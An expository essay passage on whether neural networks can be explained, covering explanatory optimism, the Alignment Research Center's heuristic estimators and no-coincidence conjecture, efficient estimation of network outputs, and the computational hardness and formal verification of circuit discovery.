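Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability depends on an assumption they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of "explanatory complexity", and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The principle fails if networks rely heavily on alien concepts, which affect the output but nobody could translate into human terms.

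Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the principle is true, and invite others to prove or refute it. Their paper contains some indirect support. A network generalises by exploiting regularities in its data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. Researchers have also recovered real algorithms from networks, such as the trigonometric method for modular addition. This is good evidence that small networks contain structure, but weaker evidence that people can always understand it, because the researchers who recognised that algorithm already knew the trigonometry.

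The paper also draws an analogy with computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can understand any other. But simulating something is different from understanding it. In principle, you could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand and still not know why it produced a particular word.

The principle is hard to test because nobody has defined the class of explanatory complexity, so a defender could always claim that an incomprehensible network falls outside it. The weak form also depends on what "most" means. An account that explained 99% of the variation in a model's output could still miss a rare and dangerous behaviour.

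### Estimates that are open to revision

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, has a different reason to expect explanations. It starts from a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers: every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal expansion of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

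To recognise a coincidence, you need to know what would happen without any special reason. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common rule of thumb. If you know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, you can estimate the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so the rule gives a probability of about $1/(\ln N)^2$ that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime. This predicts about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs below $N$, and infinitely many in total.

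An argument like this is open to revision. The same calculation wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes $x$ and $x+1$, because it leaves out the fact that one of the two numbers is always even. Accounting for shared divisibility corrects that error, but for $x$ and $x+2$ it only raises the estimate by about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues want to formalise this reasoning as a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a proof before it can return a result, the estimator always returns an estimate and revises it as new arguments are added.

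Simple designs for an estimator fail. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, but are too complicated to prove anything about. An estimator that takes the midpoint between the bounds it can prove gives each of the four combinations of values a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2. According to the paper, a reasonable estimator should have six properties, and no known estimator has them all.

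### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are arrangements of logic gates that turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits, with a different output for every input. Call a circuit surprising if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program $V$, which reads a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

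- for every surprising circuit $C$, there is some $\pi$ with $V(C, \pi) = 1$, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of $C$;
- for 99% of random circuits, there is no such $\pi$.

With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. You would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. If a random circuit behaves like a random shuffling of its inputs, the probability that none does is

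$$(1 - 2^{-10})^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024},$$

or about 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits are surprising for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and the advice can point this out. The conjecture is that every surprising circuit has a reason that fits into advice of reasonable length.

The checker has to be allowed some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest. The first $n$ bits then make no difference, so only $2^n$ cases remain, and the probability that none of them gives an output ending in $n$ zeros rises to about 37%. This structure fairly explains why such a circuit might have the property, so the checker should accept it, even though most circuits with this structure lack the property. If the checker had to reject all random circuits that lack the property, instead of 99% of random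 circuits, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a logic puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out a circuit that is surprising purely by chance. Even if the conjecture is true, people might not be able to find the advice or understand it.

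Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks and take no position on whether it is true. A coincidence is surprising only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are almost independent. They show that very wide, deep networks meet this condition only if the activation function is non-linear and averages zero over Gaussian inputs. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU does not. After one ReLU layer, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, and the correlation grows with depth.

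Their surprising property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made of $1$s and $-1$s makes all $n$ outputs negative. As stated, this property doesn't seem rare enough. Each input makes all the outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so about 37% of random networks would have the property, and no checker could accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. The property would be rare enough if it concerned only half of the outputs.

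### Predicting behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives this programme a practical target. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. According to the centre's matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, no larger than about the size of the network itself, that would let a "mechanistic" algorithm estimate this average at least as well in the same time. "Mechanistic" means roughly that the algorithm works from the network's structure, without relying on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the weights, so the principle could be true even if explanatory optimism is false.

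Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. You could estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. Observing the disaster directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

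*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) produces this kind of estimate for networks with random weights. The method summarises the activations in each layer by their means, their covariances and sometimes higher-order statistics called cumulants, then calculates how the next layer changes these numbers. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, you can calculate that its average output is $2/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.80$ without running the network on any inputs.

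They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor roughly equal to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, while that many samples would usually have included no such events.

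These networks had learned nothing, so the method didn't have to explain any learned structure. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights. They suggest that a trained network's structured and random parts might need separate treatment, and leave this to future work. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center wrote in its 2026 overview that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial case where they have to identify structure and use it in an estimate.

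### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A model with a total of 144 attention heads and MLP blocks has $2^{144}$, or about $10^{43}$, possible circuits made from them. Researchers can't test them all, and even one test can take a lot of computation if the circuit has to match the model on every input. Complexity theory can show when a fast search method is unlikely to exist. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

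Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found that many natural versions of circuit discovery in multi-layer perceptrons are intractable, and that many remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. One easier target is a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the model's behaviour and contains at least one part whose removal breaks that behaviour. Their method finds one with a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, so 1,000 parts take about 10 tests.

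Small changes to the question can greatly change how hard it is to answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies the related problem of finding a small set of input features that is enough to determine a prediction. For a single prediction by a neural network, finding the smallest such set is harder than the standard NP problems, under the usual assumptions. If the set only has to keep the prediction unchanged with high probability, no fast method can guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest size. But if the requirement is averaged over a fixed dataset, a fast method can get within a constant factor.

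The average is easier to work with because fixing another feature never lowers it. Suppose a model outputs 1 unless $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the output is 1. If you fix nothing and choose both values at random, the output stays at 1 with probability 3/4. If you fix $x_1 = 1$, the probability falls to 1/2. But averaged over all four inputs, fixing $x_1$ raises the probability of an unchanged prediction from 0.625 to 0.75. A search that uses the average can therefore remove features one at a time, because if a set of fixed features fails, so does every subset of it. These results concern input features, so they don't automatically apply to circuits.

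### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove facts about a network for a continuous range of inputs. They attach a copy of the proposed circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and ask the software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. A second test proves that the circuit keeps working when the activations outside it take any values they could take on a range of inputs.

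They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with six parts. The parts output $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The network outputs the XOR of all six, which is $x_2$.

| Type of circuit | Requirement | Parts kept in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
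| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | 1 |

The guarantee that takes the least computation is weak, since four of the five parts in the quasi-minimal circuit are unnecessary. The locally minimal circuit still contains parts 2 and 3, which cancel each other out. Finding a locally minimal circuit can require a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of parts, up to about a million for 1,000 parts. Each test may be a hard verification problem.

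Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on vision models that are standard benchmarks for verification software. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the model after even tiny changes to the input. The new circuits came with proofs that they would keep matching it, but only within chosen ranges, such as small neighbourhoods around selected images. So hardness in the worst case doesn't prevent useful guarantees for particular networks. The experiments don't show that the approach works for large language models, though, and a verified circuit still needs an interpretation.

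### Why the worst case may not apply

Hardness proofs often work by building a logic puzzle into a circuit or network. A short example from the Alignment Research Center starts with any circuit that outputs 0 or 1 for an input $x$, and the puzzle is whether some $x$ gives 1. A larger circuit is built from this one. It leaves a string $z$ alone if the output is 1 and flips every bit of $z$ if the output is 0. If $z$ starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when the output is 1. The larger circuit is therefore surprising exactly when no $x$ gives 1, so a fast test for surprising circuits would solve every such puzzle.

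There is no obvious reason why training on text or images would produce a network like that. Practical solvers for NP-hard problems often succeed on large cases because those cases have structure that the hardest ones lack. This only gives us reason to hope that interpretations of trained networks can be found, since cryptography relies on problems that seem hard even in typical cases.

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with the finished code could efficiently learn more than its inputs and outputs reveal. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Under its version of the matching sampling principle for trained networks, building the explanation should take no more time than training, up to a constant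 factor. In principle, watching training avoids the hardness results because it provides information that the finished weights may hide, but nobody has yet shown how to do this for a realistic network.

### Behaviour with no short summary

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that language models have short explanations. Much of what they do may depend on a vast number of small regularities, each of which slightly improves a few predictions. The shortest account of arbitrary facts, such as which constellation each star belongs to, is more or less a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may sometimes have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of unreliable rules of thumb. A researcher who understood one of these rules might still have millions left to describe.

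Some useful regularities may have no reason behind them. Jacob Hilton, one of the centre's researchers, points out that if you can describe about 1,000 possible patterns, and each has a 1% chance of occurring, you should expect to find about ten. Gowers's principle doesn't imply that each of them has a reason. Training searches through far more than 1,000 possibilities, so it could pick up many such accidents.

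The best reply is that an explanation can be complete without being short. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that depends on only ten of its 100 input bits and happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. There is a reason why only ten bits matter, but no reason why the figure is 49%. An algorithm that is given the ten relevant bits can check all 1,024 cases. Similarly, an explanation of a language model could describe whatever structure exists and list or calculate the rest. The matching sampling principle allows an explanation to be as long as the network, so millions of small regularities are no objection to it.

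This reply works much better for algorithms than for people. People can use a long explanation like a dictionary, provided that each question involves only a few entries. Looking up a few entries may be enough to learn why a model named the wrong constellation, but it isn't enough to rule out every dangerous output, because the danger could come from a combination of entries, an objection Nanda raised about labels for neurons.
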